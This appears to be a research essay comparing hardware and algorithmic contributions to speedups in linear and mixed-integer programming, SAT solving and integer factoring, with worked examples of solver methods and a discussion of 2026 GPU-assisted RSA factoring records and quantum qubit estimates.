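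A bigger difficulty is that the new solvers could use all eight cores, while the hardware gain of 20 comes from programs running on one, so any speedup from the other seven counts as algorithmic. If the extra cores made MIP solving 1.6 times faster on average, counting that speedup as hardware would make the two gains equal. If they made it twice as fast, algorithms' share would drop from 57 to 47 percent. The extra cores did not always help, though. A single-core run was fastest on four of the 13 hardest models that only the new solvers could finish.

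Other choices would shift the result in different directions. When Koch and colleagues kept the other cores busy with a memory-heavy program, the network-flow problems took 121 seconds instead of 56. Using that time would cut the hardware gain to 9.5 and raise algorithms' share to 63 percent in MIP and 49 percent in LP. But the old MIP time is the better of two solvers' results, while the new time is the best of six runs (three solvers, each with one thread and with eight). Reordering the constraints can change a MIP solver's running time a great deal, so the best of six runs benefits more from luck than the best of two. The choice of solver also matters. On models from the 2017 collection, the best solver for each model finished more of them in two seconds than the worst did in four hours.

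After these adjustments, the 2022 figures suggest that hardware gains since 2001 were modestly larger than algorithmic gains in LP and roughly equal to them in MIP, at least on models that both generations of solvers can solve.

### Models that the old solvers never finished

Koch and colleagues argue that their averages "considerably underestimate" algorithmic progress. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 models in the 2017 benchmark, even with a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds for the same 149 models and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

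Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives about 830. Koch and colleagues reject this figure as an estimate of the speedup, but it is a sound minimum for these models, which the main average leaves out. If hardware gained a factor of 20, algorithms would account for at least 69 percent of the total gain on these models, measured on a log scale.

The benchmark's selection rule favors the new solvers. According to the slides by Koch and colleagues, a model qualified only if at least one of the solvers then under consideration could solve it within four hours. The figure of 62 percent (149 of 240) therefore comes from models chosen because recent solvers could solve them, and it would probably be lower for the problems people were trying to solve in 2001.

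The 2003 edition of MIPLIB is a fairer test because its compilers chose the models before the progress took place. At the start, 22 of its 60 models were easy, 3 were hard and 35 had no known optimum. By the end of 2010, Koch and colleagues report, 41 were easy, 15 were hard and only 4 still had no known optimum. Faster machines helped, since "easy" means solvable within an hour on a current PC. Solver developers also had seven years to tune their programs on these models.

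Faster machines alone would probably not have done this. In the 2022 study, only 14 models took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit. Using far more computing power also had limited success. Huang and colleagues describe a parallel solver that settled 14 open MIPLIB models using up to 80,000 cores. So Koch and colleagues are right that their average misses much of what algorithms achieved in MIP, although we can't measure how much from a collection picked for solvability.

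The argument is much weaker for LP. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could solve every LP model in the test that the new ones could. The exceptions are enormous models, where memory is often the obstacle. One model from 2008, zib03, has 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, and needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. In 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX in 139 days, keeping part of the data on disk. A later machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory took 16.5 hours. That is a 200-fold speedup in about ten years, but software, cores and memory all changed, and their effects can't be separated from these two running times alone.

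### Linear programs on graphics processors

In 2022 Koch and colleagues wrote that speedups from hardware had "gone mostly stale", and that as far as they knew no leading LP or MIP solver used graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has thousands of small cores that run the same instruction on different data. This design is poorly suited to the simplex method, which takes one step after another, and to the sparse systems of equations that both simplex and barrier methods must solve.

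*First-order methods* avoid solving those systems. They only multiply the model's coefficients by lists of numbers, which a GPU can spread over its many cores. The main one in LP, the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method, adjusts a solution and a set of prices in turn. In the original diet problem, where a person needs 3 units of each nutrient, the two foods always receive equal amounts *x* and the two nutrients equal prices *y* if both start at zero. With a step length of 0.3, each round computes:

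*x*_new = max(0, *x* − 0.3 (1 − 3*y*))

*y*_new = max(0, *y* + 0.3 (3 − 3(2*x*_new − *x*)))

The first line adds food when its nutrients are worth more than its cost of 1. The second raises the price of a nutrient in short supply. It measures the shortage at a point slightly ahead of the current diet, which keeps the process from circling forever. Over the first six rounds *x* goes 0, 0.51, 1.00, 1.09, 1.04, 1.00, while *y* approaches 1/3, matching the optimal diet and prices from the simplex example.

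Each round takes little computation, but a difficult model may need many rounds, and an exact answer takes far longer than a rough one. Huang and colleagues note that GPU solvers typically work to tolerances of around one part in ten thousand. Within that limit, the GPU solver cuPDLP did well on some large relaxations of MIPLIB models. A rewritten version, cuPDLP-C, was 50 percent faster and had clear advantages over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large LPs. It also reached the top ranks of Mittelmann's public LP benchmark. These rankings compare a rough answer on a GPU with more precise answers on ordinary processors, so they somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage.

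Hardware had already changed the best choice of LP method when multicore processors began to favor barrier methods on large models. GPUs have had a larger effect, most clearly in *semidefinite programming*, a generalization of LP in which the unknown is a matrix. Huang and colleagues report that the GPU solver cuLoRADS handled problems whose matrix has ten million rows and columns in 10 to 60 seconds, where earlier solvers on ordinary processors needed at least dozens of hours. Separating the hardware and algorithmic shares of this more than thousandfold speedup would require running the new method on an ordinary processor and the old methods on a GPU. The old methods can hardly use a GPU, so most of the gain may come from the interaction between algorithm and hardware.

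MIP has benefited less from GPUs, since each node of the search tree can require different calculations and a GPU works best when all its cores run the same operation. A GPU could still speed up the first relaxation, which is solved before the tree search begins. Bixby estimated in 2012 that difficult linear programs prevented roughly 2 percent of real-world MIPs from being solved, and a faster LP method would help these models most. Even for these models, the solver would have to convert an approximate interior solution into an exact corner solution before it could branch efficiently.

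## SAT solving: new solvers on old machines

Koch and colleagues could not run the latest LP and MIP solvers on a computer from 2001, so we can only guess how solver and machine interact in those fields. Fichte and colleagues did run new SAT solvers on an old computer. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that satisfy it or proves that none exist. The task resembles a mixed-integer program in which every variable is 0 or 1 and all valid solutions are equally good.

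### How a solver searches

A formula usually comes as a list of *clauses*. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with four:

(not *a* or *b*), (not *a* or *c*), (not *b* or not *c*), (*a* or *d*)

The first clause means that if *a* is true, *b* must be true. Making *d* true and the other three variables false satisfies all four clauses. Adding a fifth clause, (*a* or not *d*), makes the formula impossible to satisfy. If *a* is true, *b* and *c* must both be true, which the third clause forbids. If *a* is false, the last two clauses require *d* to be both true and false.

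Until the late 1990s, most solvers that could prove such a result used backtracking search, known as **DPLL** after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true. If all of them are false, the solver returns to its latest guess and tries the other value.

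Suppose the formula also contains *p* and *q*, linked only by the clause (*p* or *q*), and the solver happens to start with them:

1. It guesses that *p*, *q* and *a* are true. This forces *b* and *c* to be true and breaks the third clause.
2. It changes *a* to false. This forces *d* to be true and breaks the fifth clause.
3. It changes *q* to false and runs into the same two dead ends.
4. It changes *p* to false, which forces *q* to be true, and runs into them again.

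That makes six dead ends, although *p* and *q* have nothing to do with the problem. With twenty unrelated variables that could take any value, the solver might reach the same two dead ends about a million times.

**Conflict-driven clause learning** (CDCL) avoids this repetition. After the first dead end, the solver traces the contradiction to *a* alone and adds the clause (not *a*), which holds whatever *p* and *q* are. It then cancels its guesses, sets *a* to false permanently, and finds that *d* must be both true and false. No guess is left to change, so the formula has no solution. The solver reaches two dead ends, and would reach only two even with twenty unrelated variables.

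In real problems a learned clause usually contains several variables, and the solver may learn so many clauses that it has to delete some to stay fast. The solver Grasp introduced clause learning in 1996, and Chaff made it much faster in 2001 with *watched literals*. Chaff watches only two alternatives in each clause and examines the clause only when one of them becomes false, because a clause with two open alternatives can't force any variable's value.

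### The time-leap test

Fichte et al. gathered old computers from friends and colleagues. They chose a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz Pentium III because the previous generation of processors could not use enough memory. The new machine, from 2019, had Xeon processors with a base speed of 2.6 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). These are the average numbers of problems that the three solvers on each side solved:

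| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new machine alone added 27 problems, and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, so 70 problems, about half of the gain, came from the interaction between them. Dividing the interaction equally attributes 45 percent of the gain to the machine and 55 percent to the solvers.

The interaction's apparent size depends on counting solved problems instead of comparing running times. Suppose that the new machine and the new solver each make every problem 20 times faster, and that these speedups multiply, so the interaction in running time is 1. A problem that took the old solver on the old machine 100,000 seconds takes 5,000 with either improvement and 250 with both. Only the new solver on the new machine finishes within the 900-second limit, so this problem adds one to the interaction.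 A problem that took 9,000 seconds takes 450 with either improvement, so both crossed pairs solve it and it subtracts one. The interaction can therefore be positive or negative depending on how hard the test problems are, even if solver and machine never affect each other's speedup.

Counts of solved problems can be misleading, as a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth shows. Knuth wrote programs in the styles of several periods without optimizing them for particular hardware. In a revised version of the study from 2021, Fichte and colleagues report that his plain DPLL solver solved six problems on both the old and the new machine, while his CDCL solver went from 30 to 98. They conclude that solvers benefited from modern hardware only once they had CDCL. But the new machine may well have cut both programs' running times by a similar factor. If each additional variable doubles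 the running time, a machine that is 20 times faster lets a DPLL solver handle only about four more variables, and hardly any test problems fall within that range.

### What changed in the revision

In 2020, Fichte and colleagues had not checked whether the solvers' answers were right. When they did, they found that zChaff had given nine wrong answers and that Grasp had a bug in the code that reads the formula, which made its behavior unpredictable. They replaced both with Forklift and Jerusat, solvers from 2003. They also ran the new processor at its base speed instead of 3.0 GHz to make the test easier to reproduce.

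Grasp had distorted the first result considerably. It solved 73 problems on the old machine, far more than the other old solvers, but only 76 on the new one. With only the two remaining old solvers, the gain from the new machine would have been about 40 problems instead of 27.

The next table compares the two versions. Under "Pooled", a problem counts as solved if at least one of the three solvers solved it. The last column comes from unrounded averages.

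| | Both old | Only machine new | Only solvers new | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, average | 53 | 80 | 94 | 191 | 70 |
| 2020, pooled | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 37 |
| 2021, average | 41 | 91 | 92 | 186 | 45 |
| 2021, pooled | 53 | 134 | 124 | 198 | −7 |

The interaction shrinks from 70 to 45 on average and turns slightly negative when the solvers are pooled. This is partly because the new solvers on the new machine together solved 198 of the 200 problems, which left almost no room for improvement. The comparison between new solvers on the old machine and old solvers on the new machine is more stable. In the 2020 version, the new solvers were ahead on average and tied when pooled, but they fell behind in the pooled comparison of 2021. Both versions conclude that algorithms mattered "at least as much" as hardware, but the revised numbers look more like a tie.

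The tie depends on the starting year. The hardware gap is twenty years, but all the old solvers in the revised test date from 2003, so the solvers had only 13 to 16 years to improve. Fichte and colleagues also tried solvers from before CDCL became widespread, and the best of them, SATO from 2000, solved 19 problems on the new machine. If the test had used these as the old solvers, the new solvers would have won easily on a computer from 1999. As in linear programming, algorithms account for a much larger share of the gains when the period includes the arrival of a new method.

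### The race winner on a Pentium III

MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, and in the 2020 test it solved 195 problems on the new machine, more than any other solver. On the old machine it solved only 77, while CaDiCaL solved 98 and Glucose solved 106. That was also fewer than the 93 that siege, a solver sixteen years older, solved on the new machine. The gap remained in the revision, where MapleSat19 solved 72 problems on the old machine.

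Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation. They looked for signs that the solver was running out of memory and found none. They suspected its data structures, which suit the large caches of modern processors, its rules for learning and restarting, and its strong tuning for modern hardware. Results from another solver, Lingeling, support this suspicion. Its 2013 version solved 85 problems on the old machine, while its 2019 version solved only 67.

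The time limit may also have affected the result. If the old machine was about 20 times slower, the factor that Koch and colleagues found in linear programming, it could do in 900 seconds what the new one could do in about 45. Recent competitions allow 5,000 seconds, so developers had tuned MapleSat19 for runs with about a hundred times as much computation. A strategy that helps only late in such a run would have used up time in the test without helping.

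So the test probably understates how well the new algorithms could run on old machines. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call to repeat the experiment because developers would optimize their new solvers for old hardware while the old solvers stayed unchanged.

The choice of problems could have helped either team. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, well after the old solvers appeared, and the new solvers' developers had years to practice on them. Fichte and colleagues also picked the collection partly because Glucose, one of the new solvers, did well on it in a trial run. On the other hand, they left out many recent competition problems that were too large for the old machine. They warn that the results might not hold for other problems or solvers. Each team had three solvers, and replacing two of them changed which team won the pooled comparison.

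### Yearly progress in the competitions

Grace used the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 to estimate how fast solvers improved each year. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and were solved by at least one solver each time. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios. Solving took 35 percent less time after two years, or about 19 percent less per year. This means solvers became 24 percent faster each year, close to the 22 percent a year that Koch and colleagues' results imply for MIP between 2001 and 2020.

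Part of the SAT gain came from hardware. The organizers used the same machines in 2007 and 2009, and solving time fell by 13 percent a year between them. In 2011 they switched to newer processors with four times the cache and sixteen times the memory, and the yearly reduction rose to 36 percent. Grace doubts that the new machines explain the whole difference. Still, of these figures, only the 13 percent isolates the algorithmic gain, and it means solvers became about 15 percent faster a year.

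The opening summary of Grace's report gives another range, 5 to 15 percent per year depending on the type of problem, which does not match her detailed results. Her overall figures are 19 percent for industrial and handcrafted problems. For randomly generated problems, she ranked those of each type by solving time and found yearly reductions of 12 percent at the 25th percentile and 29 percent at the 75th. Her report does not explain the mismatch, and anyone who quotes only the summary will give a lower rate than her data support.

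Harder problems gained more. On industrial and handcrafted problems, the yearly reduction in time was:

| Best time in the earlier competition | Reduction per year |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

As with the hardest MIP models, some of this pattern is probably luck, because an unusually slow first result makes a problem count as hard. The random problems may show this effect. At the 25th percentile, types that had taken less than a second took 57 percent longer two years later, while types that had taken over 100 seconds took only 12 percent as long as before. At the 75th percentile, this pattern disappeared.

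Luck also affects the overall average. Grace weighted all problems equally, regardless of how long they first took to solve, and she notes that this makes progress look slower because problems that happened to be solved quickly the first time get too much weight. Her averages also leave out problems that no solver finished in the earlier competition, as the MIP studies do. Developers could have tuned their solvers on the repeated problems, which would make progress look faster, but Grace thinks this effect was small.

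### Marques-Silva's selected problems

João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's inventors, collected examples of much larger speedups, which Grace presents alongside the competition data. One problem, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times in seven years. At the competition rate of 19 percent less time per year, the speedup over seven years would be only 4.5 times.

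Marques-Silva chose the problems afterwards to illustrate fast progress, so they are weak evidence about the average (the same issue comes up with the later survey of 113 algorithm families). It is also unclear which hardware he used. But the time to solve bf1355-638 fell by a factor of about 16,000 between 1994 and 1996, just as Grasp introduced clause learning. Faster machines could account for only a tiny part of that in two years.

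Marques-Silva later compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on a list of nine problems. PicoSAT from 2008 was at most 2.5 times as fast as MiniSat from 2003 on any problem that both solved, and it was slower on four easy ones. So even examples chosen to show rapid progress show little between 2003 and 2008, once CDCL was well established. These results differ from the competition data partly because of the choice of problems and years.

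### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who invented Grasp together, are the best-known proponents of the later claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) set out to show the opposite. They collected winning solvers from as far back as 1992, repaired them for modern compilers and ran them all on machines from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

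The repairs were extensive. Some solvers had fixed limits on the length of a clause or a line and silently cut off whatever exceeded them. In a talk later that year, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, count 9,758 lines of patches and list the number of problems that each solver solved. The columns below show four of their seven problem sets, with the number of problems in parentheses:

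| Solver | 2002 (100) | 2011 (300) | 2022 (400) | 2023 (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 2 | 19 | 14 | 51 |
| Grasp, 1997 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 | 110 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 71 | 213 | 201 | 156 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 80 | 242 | 276 | 220 |
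| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 80 | 249 | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 79 | 235 | 272 | 285 |

The repaired Grasp did badly on every set. This casts further doubt on its result of 73 problems solved on the old machine in the first time-leap test, although the test problems were different.

Solvers kept improving after 2008. Biere and colleagues describe slow progress in most years and a jump every three to five years. SatELite brought one of these jumps by simplifying the formula before the search began. Solvers from 2009 onwards also simplified it during the search. In 2016 developers started alternating between strategies suited to formulas with a solution and strategies suited to those without one. Around 2019 and 2020 they added *local search*, which gives every variable a value and then tries to repair the assignment by changing one variable at a time.

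The stagnation claim still has some merit. All these improvements belong to CDCL solvers, and no new method has replaced CDCL as CDCL replaced DPLL. The number of 2022 problems solved rose by 143 in the seven years from Chaff to MiniSat 2008, and by 91 in the next fourteen. These counts may exaggerate the slowdown, since the problems still unsolved in 2008 were the hardest ones. Whether the later gains amount to a "major breakthrough" depends mostly on how the phrase is defined, but the table shows that solvers kept improving.

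Biere and colleagues disclose that all of them have organized the competitions or entered solvers in them. They also note that developers train each solver on earlier competition problems. To limit this bias, they included problems that a solver's developers could not have seen, and a very old set, from 2002, that nobody was likely to be tuning for. MiniSat solved 67 of the 2002 problems and Kissat solved 80, so the progress does not come only from training on recent problems. Differences between consecutive winners are harder to interpret. The 2022 winner solved three fewer of the 2022 problems than the 2021 winner, but nine more of the 2023 problems.

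There is less evidence of progress outside the competitions. Many programs call a SAT solver thousands of times on slightly changed formulas. According to Biere and colleagues, a study that Marques-Silva co-wrote compared MiniSat with the winners of 2016 to 2020 on such a task and found improvement on only two families of problems. On another such task, however, the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. A user whose problems differ from those in the competitions may therefore have gained nothing, or much less than the table suggests.

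### Solvers since 2023

The 2023 column shows how much the choice of problems matters. SBVA-CaDiCaL is far ahead there but slightly behind Kissat from 2020 on the 2022 problems. Biere and colleagues suspected that several teams had submitted problems that favored their own techniques. Competitors supply many of the problems, and SAT Competition (2026) requires 20 new ones from each team. At least ten of these must take MiniSat more than a minute but take the team's own solver less than an hour. This rule biases any comparison of MiniSat with newer solvers on such problems, because it excludes those that MiniSat solves quickly and those that the team's own solver can't solve in time.

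Kissat returned to the top in 2024. University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) records that a new version won all three gold medals in the main track, well ahead of rivals descended from earlier versions. The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, was also built on Kissat and solved 276 problems. That number can't be compared with earlier years' results because both the problems and the machines changed. The main track moved to a new cluster in 2025, as slides from SAT Competition show, and the 2026 edition ran on another one in Karlsruhe, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

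Much of the recent work has gone into solvers that use many processor cores, which the time-leap test left out because old machines had nothing comparable. In 2025, SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) reports, the research group's solver won the parallel track for the first time, having led the cloud track since 2020. SAtRes (2026) gives the winning results for all three tracks of the following year:

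| Track | Time limit | Problems solved | Core-seconds available per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5,000 s | 276 | 5,000 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 s | 300 | 32,000 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 s | 301 | 160,000 |

If the three tracks used the same problems, the 32-core solver solved 24 more problems than the single-core solver in a fifth of the time. The cloud solver used 25 times as many cores as the 32-core solver and solved almost as many problems in a fifth of its time. Since a solver written for one core could not use the others, these gains come largely from the interaction between algorithm and hardware, and a test restricted to sequential solvers can't detect them.

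## Integer factoring: records that mix machines, money and mathematics

Unlike SAT competitions, which give every solver the same machine and time limit, factoring records go to whoever splits the largest number into primes, using any number of machines for any length of time. The best-known targets are products of two large primes, because the RSA cryptosystem is secure only if nobody can recover those primes. Many records come from a list of such numbers that the company RSA published as a challenge in 1991. The number in a target's name may count decimal or binary digits. RSA-250 has 250 decimal digits, but RSA-768 has 768 binary digits, or 232 decimal ones.

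Grace found that the largest factored number had grown by about 5.5 digits a year since the 1970s. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* later put the rate at 4.5 digits a year over half a century and about 6 between 1988 and 2009. The computing time needed to set a record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. Grace adjusted this time roughly for processor speed, so the increase includes faster machines, more machines and longer runs. Neither Grace nor AI Impacts determined how much of the growth in digits came from hardware.

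Sometimes a record grows only because somebody does a bigger computation. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, kept at a French computer science laboratory, lists a 176-digit record set on 2 May 2005 and a 200-digit record set by another team a week later. The second number needed roughly 15 times as much computation by the formula given below, and neither machines nor mathematics improved that much in a week.

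### Three ways to factor a number

Trial division tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one divides the number. For 1,649 it succeeds at the seventh prime, 17, and the other factor is 97. For RSA-250, whose two factors have 125 digits each, it would have to try more than 10¹²² primes.

**The quadratic sieve** looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, the number to factor. For *n* = 1,649 it works like this:

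1. Square the whole numbers just above √*n* and subtract *n*. Starting from 41, 42 and 43, this leaves 32, 115 and 200.
2. Keep the results that contain only small primes, which mathematicians call *smooth*. With a limit of 7, 32 and 200 qualify, but 115 = 5 × 23 does not.
3. Find a set of smooth results whose product is a square. Here 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
4. Multiply the matching starting numbers. 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1,649. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 1,649 must divide 114² − 80² = 34 × 194.
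5. Compute the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649, which is 17.

The method gets its name from a shortcut in step 2. The prime 5 divides the results for 42, 47, 52 and so on, and for 43, 48, 53 and so on, so a program can mark every fifth position in each sequence without testing every number. With millions of smooth results, step 3 becomes a huge system of linear equations. If a set of results gives only the trivial factors 1 and *n*, the program tries another set.

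The results in step 1 have about half as many digits as *n*, and smooth numbers of that length are rare when *n* is large. **The number field sieve**, from around 1990, tests pairs of numbers that are more likely to be smooth. It first chooses a polynomial. For example, 1,649 = 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10, so replacing 11 with *x* gives *x*³ + 2*x*² + 6*x* + 10. For small whole numbers *a* and *b*, the program then computes two values:

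*a* − 11*b* and *a*³ + 2*a*²*b* + 6*ab*² + 10*b*³

With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, the values are −12 and 5. Both are smooth, so the program keeps the pair. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the values are −10 and 19, and the program drops the pair because 19 is not smooth. As in the quadratic sieve, the program then uses linear algebra to find a combination of the kept pairs that forms squares. Because the second value comes from a number system built on a root of the polynomial, an additional step converts these into two ordinary squares. The method is not worth the effort for a number as small as 1,649.

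### An advantage that grows with the number

Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, give the general form of both running times. With the constant of 1 that is standard for the quadratic sieve, the number of steps is about:

quadratic sieve: exp[(1 + o(1)) × (ln *n*)^(1/2) × (ln ln *n*)^(1/2)]

number field sieve: exp[(1 + o(1)) × (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)]

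The term o(1) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Setting it to zero and taking *n* as a power of ten gives these exponents:

| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Advantage of the number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.39 | 36.45 | 0.35 |
| 130 | 41.31 | 41.05 | 1.3 |
| 250 | 60.49 | 54.89 | 270 |

The last column is *e* raised to the difference between the exponents. At 100 digits the number field sieve is the slower method. At 130 digits the difference is 0.26, so it is 1.3 times as fast, and at 250 digits the difference is 5.60, so it is 270 times as fast. The algorithmic gain from switching methods therefore depends on the size of the number, and Cook's objection to the LP speedup applies fully here. A later survey of 113 algorithm families tests how commonly gains depend on problem size.

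The exact values are unreliable because the o(1) term scales the whole exponent. If it raised the number field sieve's exponent by 10 percent at 250 digits, nearly all of the 270-fold advantage would disappear. At 130 digits, a 1 percent increase would make the quadratic sieve faster. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, warns against setting the term to zero and gives sin(ln ln *n*) / ln ln *n* as an example of a possible form. If the number field sieve had that term and the quadratic sieve had none, the advantage would be about 68-fold at 130 digits and 145-fold at 250, growing about twofold instead of 200-fold.

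Grace suggested measuring progress against the computing time that longer numbers should require, but found no reasonable estimate of that time. The quadratic sieve formula gives a rough one. At 6 digits a year, the 1990 record would have been about 118 digits. Factoring a 232-digit number with the quadratic sieve should take about 140 million times as much computation as factoring a 118-digit one. The record-setters of 2009 used only about 10,000 times as much, which implies that algorithms improved by a factor of about 14,000 at 232 digits. On a log scale, algorithms account for 51 percent of the progress and additional computation for 49 percent.

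This even split is uncertain. The switch of methods accounts for a factor of only about 120 in the formulas. Another factor of about 120 must come from better sieving programs, the dropped terms or errors in Grace's computing times, which she converted between two units using a round number. The 10,000-fold increase also combines faster machines with bigger budgets, although AI Impacts notes that it roughly matched the fall in computing prices, which suggests that budgets did not grow much overall.

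### RSA-768, RSA-240 and RSA-250

Later records have better documentation. Sieving, the search for smooth values, takes most of the work:

| Number | Digits | Factored | Sieving, core-years | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 1,500 | 2.2 GHz Opteron |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 794 | 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | 2,450 | 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold |

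By the formula, RSA-240 was about 2.2 times as hard to factor as RSA-768, yet its sieving took about half as many core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Sieving per core therefore became about 4.2 times as efficient. But to make the linear algebra easier, the RSA-768 team did about twice as much sieving as necessary. Counting only the necessary half lowers the gain to 2.1. Both figures combine gains from faster cores and better software. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, who factored both RSA-240 and RSA-250, write in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (2020) that a comparison with RSA-768 "would have very limited meaning".

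Boudot and colleagues ran a same-machine test on a related problem, the *discrete logarithm*. Given a prime *p* and numbers *g* and *y*, the task is to find *x* so that *g* raised to the power *x* leaves the remainder *y* when divided by *p*. A variant of the number field sieve solves it. The previous record, from 2016, had needed about 4,000 core-years of sieving for a 232-digit prime. Boudot and colleagues ran their own program on identical processors and estimated that it would need 3,100 core-years for a 240-digit prime. According to the formula, the 240-digit problem is 2.25 times as hard as the 232-digit one, so the algorithmic gain is 4,000 × 2.25 / 3,100, or a factor of about 2.9 in three years.

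On the newer Xeon Gold processors, the same sieving took 2,400 core-years. The hardware gain is therefore 3,100 / 2,400, or about 1.3, and algorithms account for 81 percent of the total speedup on a log scale. Thomé, a member of the team, concludes that "progress is not about Moore's law". But measuring in core-years excludes any gain from adding cores to each processor. If the newer processor had twice as many cores, the hardware gain per processor would be 2.6 and algorithms' share would drop to 53 percent. The test also covers only sieving, and the factor of 2.25 was calculated from the formula rather than measured.

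Most of this algorithmic gain came from known ideas and carefully chosen settings. Boudot and colleagues wrote a simulator that predicted the size of the linear algebra problem before the main computation, so they could compare settings with little computation. They also tested many numbers for smoothness at once, using an existing method that nobody had used before in a record for general numbers.

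The ten additional digits in RSA-250 came almost entirely from a larger computation, without new methods or new machines. The team factored it within three months of RSA-240, using the same software and similar settings. The full computation took 953 core-years for RSA-240 and about 2,700 for RSA-250. The ratio of 2.8 is close to the 2.7 that the formula predicts, so the formula works well for numbers of similar size when the program stays the same.

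It is hard to predict how many such efforts researchers will undertake. In 2010 Kleinjung and colleagues thought it "not unreasonable" to expect academics to factor a 1,024-bit number within a decade. By 2020 the record was 829 bits, and it had grown by fewer than two decimal digits a year since 2009. Thomé points out that a record takes a formidable amount of work and yields only one or two papers. A slowdown in the records therefore does not imply that machines or algorithms had stopped improving.

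### Graphics processors and the record in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he ran the number field sieve with a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, the program behind the two previous records. Lu moved the sieving and linear algebra to GPUs with help from AI coding agents. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, cost an estimated $414,000, and finished about two weeks after the main run began.

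Thomé estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 would take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, or about 8,100 core-years. On that basis, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores. Lu claims to have cut the cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods. That figure combines cheaper computation with a rewritten program, so much of the gain may come from the interaction between the two, as with the GPU solvers for linear programs.

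The record was broken again the same month. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits, with help from the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs. As of late November 2026, this was the largest RSA challenge number reported to have been factored. Rumors that an AI company had also broken RSA-2048, the 617-digit size in common use, were unsupported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) notes that the Anthropic paper the rumors centered on did not concern RSA.

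According to Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a project team there used GPUs and the older method, the quadratic sieve, to factor the 155-digit RSA-155 in July 2026. It is apparently the largest number anyone has factored with that method. Researchers had already factored a number of that size around 1999 with the number field sieve, so the newer method reached 155 digits on machines about a quarter of a century older. The comparison is rough because the two computations had different budgets and few people were still trying to set records with the quadratic sieve.

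### Fewer qubits for a machine that does not exist

A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm, which is far faster than either sieve for numbers of that size. Nobody has built one, so researchers estimate how many *physical qubits*, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer, the task would require. Most of them would be used to correct errors, because it takes many physical qubits to make one reliable qubit.

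Webster and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, put the requirement at 100,000 physical qubits, about a tenth of the previous estimate. The reduction comes from a family of error-correcting codes that use fewer physical qubits. It counts as an algorithmic gain because it allows a smaller machine to do the same task without better qubits.

Such an estimate separates algorithms from hardware more cleanly than any factoring record because its hardware is only a list of assumptions. For the same reason, nobody can check it with a full run. Thomé says that even for ordinary computers, people rarely take claims like "in theory, I could do that" seriously, and that teams often badly misjudge how much intermediate data a record will produce. A qubit count also leaves out running time. A machine that needs a tenth of the qubits but runs ten times as long would be easier to build but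 would use just as many qubit-hours per factorization.

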